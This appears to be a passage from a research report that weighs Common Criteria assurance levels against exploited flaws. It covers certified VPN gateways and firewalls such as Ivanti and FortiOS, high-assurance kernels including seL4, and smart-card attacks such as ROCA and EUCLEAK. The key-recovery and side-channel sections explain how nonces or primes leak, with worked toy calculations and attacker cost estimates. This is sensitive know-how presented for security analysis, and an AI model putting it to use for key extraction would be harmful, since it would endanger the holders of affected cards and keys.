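The public record of z/OS vulnerabilities is too thin to support a comparison. IBM publishes advisories for AIX but gives details of z/OS vulnerabilities only to registered customers. Few independent researchers have a mainframe to experiment on. A short list of public flaws in z/OS is therefore weak evidence of good code.

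Apple's Mac OS X 10.3.6 received only an EAL3 certificate in January 2005, yet no worm on the scale of Blaster or Conficker ever struck Mac OS X. It had far fewer users than Windows, so a worm would have had fewer machines to infect. Shapiro judged in his essay that Unix-based systems such as Linux were no better than Windows in the requirements they met, but were harder to break into. If he was right, the systems differed in design and programming in a way that is not reflected in the profile or the level.

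These systems also make it hard to describe a typical EAL4+ record. The share of products with known vulnerabilities, which Kaluvuri and colleagues measured, does not distinguish between a flaw that requires a login and one that enables a worm.

### Systems above EAL4

A few operating systems have reached higher levels. STOP, which runs on BAE Systems' XTS-400 server and separates information of different classification levels, reached EAL5+ in March 2005. INTEGRITY-178B, Green Hills Software's system for aircraft and other embedded uses, reached EAL6+ in September 2008 on a single type of processor card. Before the Common Criteria, the US government graded systems under its own 1985 criteria, known as the Orange Book. The highest class, A1, required a formal specification of the design and proofs about its security. GEMSOS, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls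 the hardware and separates other programs), was part of a system graded A1.

None of these systems has a public record of vulnerabilities like that of Windows, and the people who built them regard this as proof of their methods. Roger Schell, who designed GEMSOS and co-founded the company behind it, wrote in 2016 that at least half a dozen systems based on such kernels had faced hostile governments for years, some for decades, without a reported security patch. Dan O'Dowd, the chief executive of Green Hills, advertises his expertise in software that never fails and cannot be hacked. Both men know the systems well, but they have also had a commercial interest in promoting them.

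These systems are likely to contain fewer flaws because they are small and their designers planned for a thorough evaluation from the start instead of documenting a finished product. Size alone could make a large difference. Jarvis cites an estimate of 60 million lines of code for Windows 2000. If programmers left one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines, Windows 2000 would have 6,000 of them, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would have one. The small kernel would then normally have an almost empty vulnerability record, even if its evaluators found nothing.

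The comparison is too favorable to the small kernel, however, because a kernel cannot do much alone. Customers add network software, drivers and applications, which can have their own flaws. In 2019, researchers reported five vulnerabilities in a remote command shell for INTEGRITY 5.0.4, a commercial relative of INTEGRITY-178B. The shell was an additional component outside the kernel that reached EAL6+, so its flaws do not count against that certificate. But they show that a product family's reputation for security does not cover all the software that runs on it.

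SYSGO's *Certification hacking the Paper Tiger* examines the Security Target of QNX Neutrino 6.4, an operating system for embedded devices. The evaluation covered only the kernel and one programming library, and assumed that everyone who writes programs for the device is friendly, trained and follows the guidance. SYSGO concludes that certification on these terms covers protection against accidental mistakes but not attacks. SYSGO sells a competing operating system, but it bases its argument on passages quoted from the Security Target.

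The lack of reported patches is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. STOP and INTEGRITY-178B are expensive and run in few places, and independent researchers rarely get access to them. If a foreign intelligence service broke into one, neither the attacker nor the victim would be likely to disclose it. Military users may have commissioned thorough attacks on these systems, but if they did, the results are mostly secret. The record is consistent with both excellent software and software that hardly anyone outside government has tested. Windows, by contrast, has faced millions of attackers and thousands of researchers.

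### seL4: proof without the certificate

The seL4 kernel helps to separate these explanations because its source code is public and its developers proved something much stronger than a certificate requires. In 2009, a research group in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as specified. Within the limits of the proof, this rules out whole classes of mistakes, including buffer overflows like those that Blaster and Sasser exploited. An overflow would make the kernel do something the specification does not allow, and the proof would fail.

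The group found 16 defects by testing the first C version and another 144 through the proof. Not every defect was a security flaw, and the counts depend on how thoroughly the group had tested before it began the proof. They still illustrate how many defects can remain in a small, carefully designed program after its developers have tested it.

Even EAL7 does not require a mathematical proof that the source code follows the formal design. The seL4 proof covers this step, but it did not lead to a Common Criteria certificate. If seL4 has fewer flaws than other kernels, the reason is therefore its proof and design, not an assurance level. If a kernel had both such a proof and a certificate, nobody could separate their effects.

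Attacks also provide some evidence. In a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter on seL4. Professional attackers were given control of one Linux system on that computer but could not break out of it to reach the other functions. This was a limited test of one configuration, but it involved known attempts to break in, whereas the lack of patches for an older military system does not show that anyone tried to attack it.

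The original proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and a small amount of assembly code were correct. The group later extended it to the compiled program for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof does not cover attacks that infer secrets from the time an operation takes, or mistakes in software running on the kernel. It also cannot show whether the specification requires the right things, the same weakness that critics found in the Windows certificates.

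## Certified network equipment and attacks in the field

Firewalls, routers and VPN gateways (devices that let staff reach an organisation's internal network from outside) are often exposed to the internet, and an attacker who takes one over gains a way into the network behind it. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists many flaws in such equipment, which makes it possible to study attacks as well as reported flaws. Attackers have exploited severe flaws in network products certified at EAL4+ as well as in products with low-level certificates. The cases are too few, and too dependent on which products attackers prefer, to show whether the higher level made attacks less likely.

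### How a flaw enters the catalogue

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to US federal civilian agencies, established the catalogue and required the agencies to fix the flaws in it. One condition for adding a flaw is evidence that it has been exploited. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, failed attacks count as exploitation, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to observe attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does publishing a program that demonstrates an attack. An entry therefore shows that somebody tried to use the flaw, but not necessarily that they broke into a real organisation.

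CISA gets its evidence of exploitation from researchers, vendors, government partners and commercial threat intelligence services. SC Media reports that CISA adds flaws to its list within 24 hours of receiving evidence. Outsiders cannot always check that evidence. SecurityWeek noted that some entries seemed to have no public reports of attacks, although CISA had confirmed that every listed flaw had been exploited.

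Newly exploited flaws may be missing at first. CISA acknowledges that such a flaw may have no CVE number and that even the manufacturer may not be tracking the first attacks. The requirement that users have a clear remedy probably excludes fewer flaws, because CISA also accepts removing an obsolete product from the network as a remedy.

Missing information in the catalogue's entries is the larger problem for comparing assurance levels. Each flaw gets one entry, whether attackers used it against one ministry or ten thousand companies. The catalogue also does not record whether the victims were running a certified version, or whether the flaw was in a function that evaluators had examined. Researchers have to work that out from the certification documents and the vendor's advisories.

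### Ivanti Connect Secure

Ivanti Connect Secure is a VPN gateway. NIAP certified version 22.2 on 23 February 2024, about six weeks after Ivanti disclosed that attackers were breaking into its gateways.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Attackers are using two unknown flaws together |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses both flaws, CVE-2023-46805 and CVE-2024-21887 |
| 31 January | Ivanti discloses two more flaws and releases its first patches, but none for version 22.2; CISA orders federal civilian agencies to disconnect all the gateways by 2 February |
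| 6 February | The evaluators search public sources for vulnerabilities for the last time |
| 14 February | Ivanti releases a patched build for the 22.2 branch, 22.2R4.1 |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies build 22.2R3 |
| 4 April | Four more flaws become public |

The first of the two original flaws lets an attacker skip the login, and the second lets anyone with administrator access run any command. Rapid7, a security company, explains that an attacker who combined them could take full control of the gateway without a password. According to Ivanti, both affected every supported version. Attackers were also exploiting CVE-2024-21893, one of the two flaws added on 31 January. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies two days to disconnect the gateways because some attackers had found ways around the earlier mitigations and hidden their traces from Ivanti's detection tool.

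The certified build, 22.2R3, was older than the patched build, 22.2R4.1. Ivanti stated that its February patches resolved all previously disclosed vulnerabilities, so a customer needed 22.2R4.1 or a temporary mitigation to be safe from the known attacks. Nine days after 22.2R4.1 came out, the certificate still covered only 22.2R3. A customer who installed exactly the certified software without the mitigation would have had a gateway that attackers already knew how to take over.

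NIAP's *Validation Report for the Ivanti Connect Secure 22.2* (2024) does not mention the attacks. It states that the evaluators searched public databases and that any relevant vulnerabilities "have been mitigated", but does not explain how. The evaluators may have relied on Ivanti's temporary mitigation, a configuration file that blocked the vulnerable addresses on the gateway. They may also have decided that some of the flaws were irrelevant to the functions in the Security Target.

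That second explanation is plausible for CVE-2024-21893, which is in the component that handles SAML, a standard that lets users log in to several services at once. The evaluation covered the administrators' login, the web interface for managing the gateway, logging, encryption and software updates. It excluded the VPN functions, which are the main reason to buy the product, and SAML single sign-on. Customers could still use these functions in the certified configuration, but without any assurance that they worked correctly.

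The two original flaws are harder to classify. NIAP describes a product that gives no access to administrative functions before login and does not let administrators run arbitrary commands through its management interfaces. The flaws contradict both descriptions. But attackers reached them through the REST API, an interface meant for other programs rather than for people using a web browser. The 2024 report does not include this interface in its list of excluded functions, but *NIAP's Validation Report for the Ivanti Connect Secure 22.7R2 (2025)*, which covers the next certified version, lists it as something customers may not enable. Based on the 2024 documents, the flaws are better counted as inside the boundary, although the laboratory may have seen it differently.

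Of the 43 CVEs that sec-certs' *Ivanti Connect Secure 22.2* matches to the product, 34 were published after the certificate. The four from April 2024 were in the SAML component and in IPsec, one of the excluded VPN functions. At least one of the 34, CVE-2025-22457, is in the KEV catalogue. It is a buffer overflow in the gateway's web server that Ivanti disclosed in April 2025. Ivanti had already fixed it in a newer version two months earlier, but had treated it as an ordinary bug. The overflow accepted only digits and full stops, and Ivanti believed that nobody could use it to run code, but attackers found a way to do so. An evaluator who had discovered the overflow could also have rated it as unexploitable.

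NIAP certified version 22.7R2 in June 2025, and the evaluation again excluded the VPN functions. During the eight months of testing, Ivanti disclosed both CVE-2025-22457 and another exploited flaw, CVE-2025-0282, which affected the original 22.7R2 release. The evaluators searched public sources on 4 June and found no open vulnerabilities. They may have tested a build that included the fixes, but a buyer cannot tell because the report gives the version only as 22.7R2, without an update number.

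These evaluations provide little evidence about high assurance levels, because they followed a Protection Profile for network devices that requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis. NIAP states that the evaluators did not specifically look for vulnerabilities beyond the "obvious" ones, which it defines as those that evaluators discover while carrying out the prescribed steps. Their failure to find unknown flaws is therefore unsurprising. The handling of flaws that were already public is open to more serious criticism, because even AVA_VAN.1 requires a search for them.

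### Five certified products

The table compares the Ivanti gateway with four other certified products, whose certificate dates and levels come from Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. The flaws are examples from the KEV catalogue, not a full list, and all of them affect the certified version number.

| Product and version | Certificate | Exploited flaws and month of disclosure | Inside the evaluated boundary? |
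|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti Connect Secure 22.2R3 | Protection Profile, February 2024 | CVE-2023-46805, CVE-2024-21887 and CVE-2024-21893 (January 2024); CVE-2025-22457 (April 2025) | CVE-2024-21893 no; the others probably |
| F5 BIG-IP 14.1.2 | EAL1, November 2020 | CVE-2021-22986 (March 2021); CVE-2022-1388 (May 2022); CVE-2023-46747 (October 2023) | Possibly; all three bypass the administrators' login |
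| Fortinet FortiOS 6.2.7 | EAL4+, October 2021; Protection Profile, January 2022 | CVE-2022-42475 (December 2022); CVE-2023-27997 (June 2023); CVE-2024-21762 (February 2024) | Unclear; all three are in the SSL VPN |
| Cisco Firepower Threat Defense 6.4 | EAL4+, October 2022 | CVE-2023-20269 (September 2023); CVE-2024-20353 (April 2024) | Probably; the certificate includes Cisco's AnyConnect VPN software |
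| Fortinet FortiOS 7.0.7 | EAL4+, August 2023 | CVE-2024-21762 and CVE-2024-23113 (February 2024); CVE-2024-55591 (January 2025); CVE-2025-59718 (December 2025); CVE-2026-24858 (January 2026) | CVE-2024-55591 yes; CVE-2024-21762 probably; the others unclear |

Several of these flaws let an attacker take over the device without a password. Attackers exploited severe flaws in products certified at EAL1 and EAL4+, and in one certified only against a Protection Profile.

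### FortiOS at EAL4+

FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls, is a better test of a higher assurance level than the Ivanti gateway, because its EAL4+ evaluation covered more of what customers use. *Certification Report FortiOS 7.0.7* (Brown, 2023) lists the firewall, VPN, remote administration, antivirus and intrusion prevention among the evaluated functions. The vendor's tests covered every security interface. The laboratory analysed the design for weaknesses, ran scanning tools, searched public sources and devised penetration tests, and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

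The evaluators' own testing took two weeks in total. That is a short time to test a product with so many functions, each of which handles data that outsiders can send, even if the evaluators had already studied the design and part of the source code. Figures for testing time are rarely public.

sec-certs' *Fortinet, Inc. FortiOS 7.0.7* matches 114 CVEs to this certificate. Of these, 31 were public before the certification date, including two that attackers had used against the SSL VPN, which lets users connect through an ordinary encrypted web connection. It would be wrong to conclude that the laboratory overlooked them. The software matches products by version number, but Fortinet submitted a special build called FIPS-CC-70-7, which may have contained fixes that the ordinary 7.0.7 release lacked. According to Brown, the evaluators also dismissed some potential vulnerabilities because the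 manual told customers how to avoid them.

The flaws disclosed after August 2023 are stronger evidence. CVE-2024-21762, disclosed six months after certification, lets an attacker run code through the SSL VPN without logging in. It affects every ordinary release from 7.0.0 to 7.0.13. Fortinet had prepared the special build before the flaw was public, so the build very probably contained it. CVE-2024-55591 lets an attacker gain the highest administrator rights without logging in. The certification report states that the product requires identification and authentication for all administrator access, so this flaw contradicts a claim that the evaluators checked at EAL4+.

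Other flaws count less clearly against the evaluation because they are in functions that the certification report does not mention. CVE-2024-23113 is in the service that connects a firewall to Fortinet's central management product, and the two most recent flaws in the table are in a login through Fortinet's cloud service. These flaws still matter to a buyer, because an attacker who enters through an unexamined login can also control the examined firewall.

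The EAL4+ evaluation therefore did not keep exploited flaws out of the functions it covered, though it may have prevented other flaws that the public documents do not mention. In an article on Fortinet's community site, Jonathan_Body_FTNT warns customers that the assurance level "does not measure the security of the system itself".

### Comparing certificates within a product line

Canada's scheme certified FortiOS 6.2.7 at EAL4+ in October 2021 and against a Protection Profile three months later. Both certificates cover the same version of the same product, so every flaw in the code affects both. If evaluators at EAL4+ found a flaw and Fortinet fixed it, customers who had bought the product for its other certificate would benefit too. A study that counted exploited flaws per certificate would therefore find no difference between EAL4+ and the Protection Profile, however much the EAL4+ evaluation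 had improved the software.

The same difficulty affects the 7.0 line. NIAP certified FortiOS 7.0 in July 2024, almost a year after the Dutch EAL4+ certificate for 7.0.7. It used profiles for network devices, firewalls and VPN gateways, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2024) gives the assurance level only as "PP Compliant". A study would have to treat the related versions as one product line with two kinds of evaluation, not as independent products.

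SecurityInformed reports that Pulse Connect Secure 9.1, the predecessor to Ivanti's gateway, was also certified under the network device profile. Attackers exploited a severe flaw in that version, CVE-2021-22893, in 2021. Both generations had serious problems, but because both were certified under the same profile, comparing them can't show what an EAL4+ evaluation would have changed.

There is no clear pattern across vendors. The time from certification to the next disclosure of an exploited flaw was about four months for the F5 product at EAL1 and thirteen months for Ivanti. For the three EAL4+ certificates, it was about six, eleven and fourteen months. These intervals depend partly on how widely each product was used and how much attackers wanted to reach its owners. They also run only from certification to disclosure, although the software was often older than its certificate and attackers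 may have known about a flaw long before it was disclosed.

The table also cannot show what share of certified products attackers exploit at each level, because all five products were included for having been exploited. Calculating that share would also require data on certified products without KEV entries. One apparent example is genuscreen 8.0, a German firewall and VPN product certified in April 2023 at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, one grade above the vulnerability analysis that FortiOS received. Deeper analysis may explain the lack of an entry, but genuscreen is also far less widely used than FortiOS, so attackers have less reason to study it.

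The Fort Fox data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, has a certificate at the top of the scale, EAL7+, and also appears to have no KEV entry. It does not provide a VPN or many of the other FortiOS services in which attackers found flaws. Its better record may therefore be due as much to its narrow function as to the evaluation.

### No study of levels and exploited flaws

No known published study relates EALs to KEV entries. In *Vulnerability information*, sec-certs describes the data it links to certificates but does not mention KEV.

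A first version of such a study would be fairly easy, because KEV entries have CVE numbers and the project already matches those numbers to certificates. Researchers could count the exploited flaws in each product at each level, including zeros for products without any. As the FortiOS and Ivanti cases show, they would then need to check by hand which build the laboratory examined and whether it already contained a fix. They would also have to check the evaluated boundary and match products by exposure, as any fair comparison of levels requires.

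## Certified chips and smart cards that researchers broke

Few firewalls or operating systems go beyond EAL4+, so chips and smart cards provide most of the evidence about the higher levels. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers published five attacks that extract secret keys from certified chips or from products built on them. One of the flaws went undetected through about 80 evaluations. No known theft or forgery has used any of these attacks, a better record than that of the certified network equipment in the previous section.

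### Why chips have high levels and few CVEs

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97% of certified smart cards are at EAL4 or above. Smart cards also account for 72% of all active certificates at those levels.

A bank card or passport has to protect its keys even from a thief who can examine it in a laboratory. Manufacturers therefore build these products around a secure element, a small chip that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Buyers often require AVA_VAN.5, a level at which evaluators attack the physical chip as well as its software.

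Secure elements are also easier to examine than most products. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) explains that their makers keep the hardware, software and external communication as simple as possible. Vendors can share the cost of evaluation too. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory first evaluates the chip, and a card maker who builds on it then only has to show that the card uses the chip correctly.

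Public databases contain so little about these products (two distinct vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates) that the sec-certs study left them out of its correlations. Even well-known flaws have incomplete records. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the CVE for ROCA, the most serious case, at first mentioned only TPMs (Trusted Platform Modules, chips that store a computer's keys). The CVE's product list was mostly laptops, although the flaw also affected most of the manufacturer's smart cards.

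### ROCA: keys that anyone could calculate

ROCA was a flaw in software that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its chips. According to *ROCA*, by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research group that helped discover the flaw, it had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a comment by the security company RSA, lists the certification levels as EAL5+ for the smart card chip and EAL4+ for the TPM.

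The software generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who works out the two primes can compute the private key. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime with the formula k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M), where M is the product of many small primes and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M.

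If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but a prime from the formula could leave only 12. With the much larger M that Infineon used, the formula allows only a tiny fraction of the usual remainders. An attacker can try each one, using a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996 to find the rest of the prime.

The attacker needs only the public key and enough computing time. In a presentation in Estonia, Ansper (2017) estimated that a 2048-bit key has about 2³⁴ (17 billion) candidates to test, that each test takes a fifth of a second, and that the whole search would take about 140 years on one processor core. The work is easy to split between cores, so 1,000 cores would finish in about seven weeks.

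The discoverers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Estonian officials assumed €80,000 per identity card, or €60 billion for all 750,000 cards, and concluded that large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable. cr.yp.to (2017), the blog of the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, argued that real costs were thousands of times lower. That would be at most tens of euros per card, which would require a faster algorithm or much cheaper computing than the discoverers assumed. Even at the discoverers' price, an attacker could afford to impersonate one valuable target.

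The flaw became public in October 2017, at least five years after the first certificates. In their March 2026 slides, Matyas and Svenda say it affected more than a billion devices. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu warned customers. Estonians used the affected cards to sign documents and vote online, and the government began blocking the vulnerable keys on 3 November.

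anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) relays the statement of Estonian officials that they had no evidence of identity theft. This is only moderately reassuring. An attacker who calculates a private key never touches the victim's card, and the resulting signatures look genuine.

The laboratories had some warning that a certified card could produce weak keys. cr.yp.to's *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* describes an earlier case involving a Renesas chip certified at EAL4+. In 2013, researchers calculated the private keys of 184 Taiwanese citizens from a public directory of more than two million keys. Poor random numbers caused this flaw, rather than Infineon's formula, but both flaws made primes too predictable.

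### How a signature can reveal a key

The other four attacks target ECDSA, a digital signature method that needs a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. The chip calculates one part of the signature as s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N, where k is the nonce, d is the private key, h is a number derived from the message, r is the other part of the signature, and N is a fixed public number. The inverse k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k and reduced modulo N.

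Anyone who learns the nonce k for one signature can calculate the private key: d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N. Suppose N is 23, k is 5, h is 7, r is 3 and d is 4, which makes s 13. An attacker who knows k calculates 5 × 13 − 7 = 58, then multiplies by 8, the inverse of 3 modulo 23, to get 464. The remainder after dividing by 23 is 4, the private key. Real values of N have about 77 digits, but the calculation is the same.

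A side-channel attack gets information about the nonce from physical effects of the calculation, such as its duration or the chip's electromagnetic radiation. A few bits of the nonce from each of many signatures can be enough to calculate the private key.

### TPM-Fail and Minerva

Two research groups published attacks of this kind in 2019. In both, signing was slightly faster when the nonce was smaller, so precise timing revealed which signatures used small nonces.

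Researchers found the TPM-Fail vulnerability in the ST33TPHF2ESPI, a TPM from STMicroelectronics that the French scheme had certified only a year earlier. They gave its level as EAL4+. They recovered a private key by timing fewer than 40,000 signatures, using only software on the same computer. They also recovered a VPN server's key from an Intel TPM over a network in about five hours.

The researchers named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six by comparing firmware versions. No known attack on real users has exploited the flaw.

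The Minerva attack affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, which was certified in France in 2012. Janovsky and colleagues count the card among products with high assurance levels but do not give its exact level. The attack's discoverers needed about 2,100 timed signatures, which an attacker who could get the card to sign could collect with an ordinary card reader. They published the attack seven years after the card was certified, and there is no known misuse of it.

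A mistake in combining two certified products probably caused Minerva. The card used an Atmel cryptographic library certified in 2009. The library's Security Target described a secure and a fast set of functions for this kind of cryptography, and stated that the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure power consumption. The discoverers think the card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake.

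If so, the library's certificate described the risk correctly. The card's evaluators should have noticed the mistake, because a composite evaluation is supposed to check that a card uses the certified component as the component's documentation requires. A card can therefore be vulnerable even though it contains a secure, laboratory-examined function for the same task.

### Google's Titan security key

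A security key is a small device that confirms a login by signing a message. In January 2021, the French company NinjaLab showed that it could copy a signing key stored in Google's Titan security key, which contained an A7005a chip made by NXP. The attack also applied to smart cards with NXP's related P5 chips. The German scheme had certified the vulnerable cryptographic library in 2010. Janovsky and colleagues also include this case among those with high assurance levels, again without giving the number.

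The chip's radiation during an ECDSA signature revealed information about the nonce. According to Roche, who did the research with colleagues, an attacker needed about ten hours with the device and then about six hours of calculation. *Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements*, by Tangem, which sells card-shaped cryptocurrency wallets, puts the cost of the equipment at about $13,000. The attacker also had to open the plastic case, which left visible damage, and usually needed the victim's password.

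The attack came more than ten years after the library was certified. The sec-certs software linked the CVE to seven certificates, and a further search found 15 others, mostly for electronic passports, that referred to the vulnerable library. Those passports may be vulnerable, but nobody has demonstrated the attack on them. There is no known misuse of the flaw.

### EUCLEAK: one flaw, about 80 evaluations

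Roche found the next flaw in the YubiKey 5, a widely used competitor to the Titan. Its Infineon chip had one of the highest assurance levels in these cases. BSI, the German cybersecurity agency that runs the national scheme, certified the chip and its elliptic-curve library at EAL6 with flaw remediation added (BSI, 2014). It certified the same library version again at the same level, which includes AVA_VAN.5 (BSI, 2018).

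The flaw was in the calculation of k⁻¹. Infineon used Euclid's algorithm, which is a series of divisions. For N = 23 and k = 5, the chip would divide 23 by 5, then 5 by the remainder 3, then 3 by 2, and finally 2 by 1. The results, without remainders, are 4, 1, 1 and 2. Anyone who knows these four numbers can work backwards to the fraction 23/5 and so to the nonce.

How long each step took on Infineon's chip depended on the numbers involved, and Roche could measure these times from the chip's radiation. Infineon multiplied the nonce by a random 32-bit number before each calculation as a defence. But there are only about 4.3 billion such numbers, so an ordinary computer can try them all.

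An attacker has to open the YubiKey and record its radiation for a few minutes. Roche's calculation took about 24 hours, but he expects that more engineering work would reduce this to less than one hour. He estimates that suitable equipment, including a computer, costs about €10,000. He used an oscilloscope that cost €30,000 more for the YubiKey, but he is confident that the cheaper one in his estimate would have been sufficient. The attacker has to make a separate recording for each online account and may also need the victim's password.

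Developing the attack was much harder and took Roche two years, with long breaks. He gave up on it in 2023 but later returned to it. He first had to find a product with a similar chip that would let him load keys he already knew. He chose a Feitian smart card, which sec-certs' *Feitian FT-JCOS v1.0/0.106.13 running on Infineon M7892 B11* lists at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5.

Roche published the attack in September 2024, ten years after the first certificate for the YubiKey's chip and library. He estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's products for more than 14 years, during which they passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The laboratories had access to the source code, which Roche lacked.

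All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 are vulnerable, and their owners cannot update them. Roche believes that every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own library for such calculations is also vulnerable. These may include chips in passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Large card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own libraries, so many cards with Infineon chips are probably safe. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that, according to BSI, the German identity card is not vulnerable. As with the other attacks, no misuse is known.

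### What happened to the certificates

After the disclosure, BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software. BSI (2024) publicly describes one of them, certified at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, as containing "optimizations and bugfixes", which does not make the reason for the new certificate obvious.

Roche's conference slides, *EUCLEAK* (2025), list nine other new certificates at AVA_VAN.5 and mark each "Vulnerable ECC Library". A certificate marked this way can also cover a corrected version of the library. The Dutch certificate, which appears in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, offers three versions as options, two of which are on Roche's list of affected versions and one on his list of corrected versions. A buyer who sees only the new date and AVA_VAN.5 would not know which version a particular card contains.

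Before the disclosure, the title of the YubiKey chip's certificate had already stopped listing an elliptic-curve library, although the level was still EAL6 with flaw remediation (BSI, 2022). YubiKeys sold after that date still used Infineon's flawed library until Yubico replaced it in May 2024, so they ran code that the chip's current EAL6+ certificate did not list.

### A recent attack on an eSIM

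An attack reported in July 2025 is harder to relate to an assurance level. It targeted an eSIM, a chip that stores a mobile subscription electronically instead of on a removable card. The Polish company Security Explorations said it had broken into an eSIM made by Kigen and extracted a private key that network operators trust. With that key, it could download operators' subscription data in readable form.

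The researchers used publicly known keys from a test profile that many manufacturers shared to install their own program, which then escaped the restrictions the chip's software should have imposed. The first step required physical access to the chip. Because the attack depended partly on the test profile and did not break the chip's cryptography, it is weaker evidence about chip evaluation than ROCA or EUCLEAK. But it shows that attackers may be able to avoid the hardware that laboratories test most intensively.

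### How one library spreads a flaw

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of certified smart cards refer to another certified product whose components or evaluation results they reuse, compared with about 3% of certified products outside smart cards and closely related devices. Reuse saves money and lets a laboratory concentrate on one library instead of dozens, but any flaw the laboratory misses ends up in every product that uses the library.

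The sec-certs software linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. A search for the vulnerable library's version number on the official Common Criteria website found only 32 certificates. Seventy-seven certified products depended directly or indirectly on one vulnerable Infineon chip, more than on any other product in the dataset.

The 119 certificates are unconfirmed candidates. A card may use the chip but generate its RSA keys with different software, or a document may mention an older product only for comparison. The researchers manually checked 245 such references to other widely used products and found that 69% involved using the whole component. If the same share applied to ROCA, about 80 of the 119 products would contain a vulnerable component.

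Following certificate references can also miss affected products, such as Estonia's identity card. In June 2017, four months before the public disclosure, an Austrian organisation sent EU governments a notice about two vulnerable card products. Janovsky and colleagues later traced the two products to their Infineon chips and found more than a hundred certificates that referred to those chips. This search did not find Estonia's card because the card had a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until the beginning of September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

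The 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK were not independent searches, because laboratories can reuse results from earlier evaluations of the same component. The German and Dutch schemes also require a new evaluation of the oldest component in a composite product every 18 months, which adds certificates without necessarily adding a fresh examination of every function. EUCLEAK reflects one mistake by Infineon and an unknown number of missed opportunities to find it. For the same reason, counting the 135 certificates affected by ROCA as 135 separate failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence against high assurance levels.

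### Did the highest grade fail?

Critics can point out that AVA_VAN.5 is meant to cover attacks of this kind. Evaluators at that grade look specifically for information leaking through timing and radiation. Roche writes that he was surprised to find that a calculation involving such a sensitive number varied in duration. He could see the variation in his recordings before he understood how to exploit it, and a laboratory with the source code could have seen that the algorithm's steps depended on secret numbers.

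ROCA supports the same criticism for a different reason. The flaw was in the mathematics of a function that Infineon had designed itself. According to cr.yp.to, Infineon said that BSI had certified the function and that no mathematical weakness had come to light during certification. Infineon meant this as a defence, but it also means that the evaluators examined the function and missed the flaw. Ansper put his conclusion in a slide title, "Certified is not Secure".

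It is less clear that these products should have failed under the rules, which allow weaknesses that take enough effort to exploit. EUCLEAK took a specialist two years to develop. After BSI had examined the attack, however, the affected TPMs met the security criteria only with updated software, according to heise online. The attack was therefore within the limit for AVA_VAN.4 once Roche had published it. This does not mean the original verdicts were wrong, because publishing an attack lowers its score. Kondziela (2025) writes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security company NCC Group had already received a request to reproduce EUCLEAK before the end of 2024.

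### Do the attacks matter in practice?

Defenders of certification reply that such attacks need specialists, costly equipment and physical access, so they rarely threaten ordinary users. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) gives EUCLEAK a CVSS score of 4.9 out of 10 for these reasons. The table compares what an attacker needs once the method is known.

| Attack | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
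| ROCA | The public key | Many ordinary computers |
| TPM-Fail | Software running on the victim's computer | None |
| Minerva | A card that signs about 2,100 messages | Ordinary card reader |
| Titan | The opened device for about ten hours | About $13,000 |
| EUCLEAK | The opened device for a few minutes | About €10,000 |

The argument fits Titan and EUCLEAK well. An attacker who wants to break into thousands of accounts would have to steal and open thousands of security keys. Tricking people into revealing their passwords would be much easier. NinjaLab itself advises users to keep using an affected YubiKey, because logging in without a security key would be more dangerous.

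It fits the other three attacks less well. All three took specialists to develop, but TPM-Fail and Minerva need no expensive equipment, and ROCA needs no access to the device. An attacker anywhere could choose a victim from a directory of public keys and start computing the private key. The high cost of breaking each key made attacks on millions of people unlikely, but neither EAL5+ nor the chip's physical security made a targeted ROCA attack any harder.

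Even so, no victim of ROCA has been confirmed. Estonia blocked its vulnerable keys within weeks of the public disclosure, and criminals had cheaper ways to steal money. Intelligence services might have been more interested in forging signatures, but they would have kept any success secret. The absence of known victims therefore reflects attackers' incentives and how visible the attack was more than how well the evaluation worked.

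### The case that high levels work for chips

The best argument for high levels is that only a few practical attacks on certified chips have become public in more than two decades, even though people carry billions of smart cards and thieves can take them apart at leisure. In the cases above, researchers usually broke the product five to ten years after certification. Among the certified network products in the previous section, the next exploited flaw became public after four to fourteen months.

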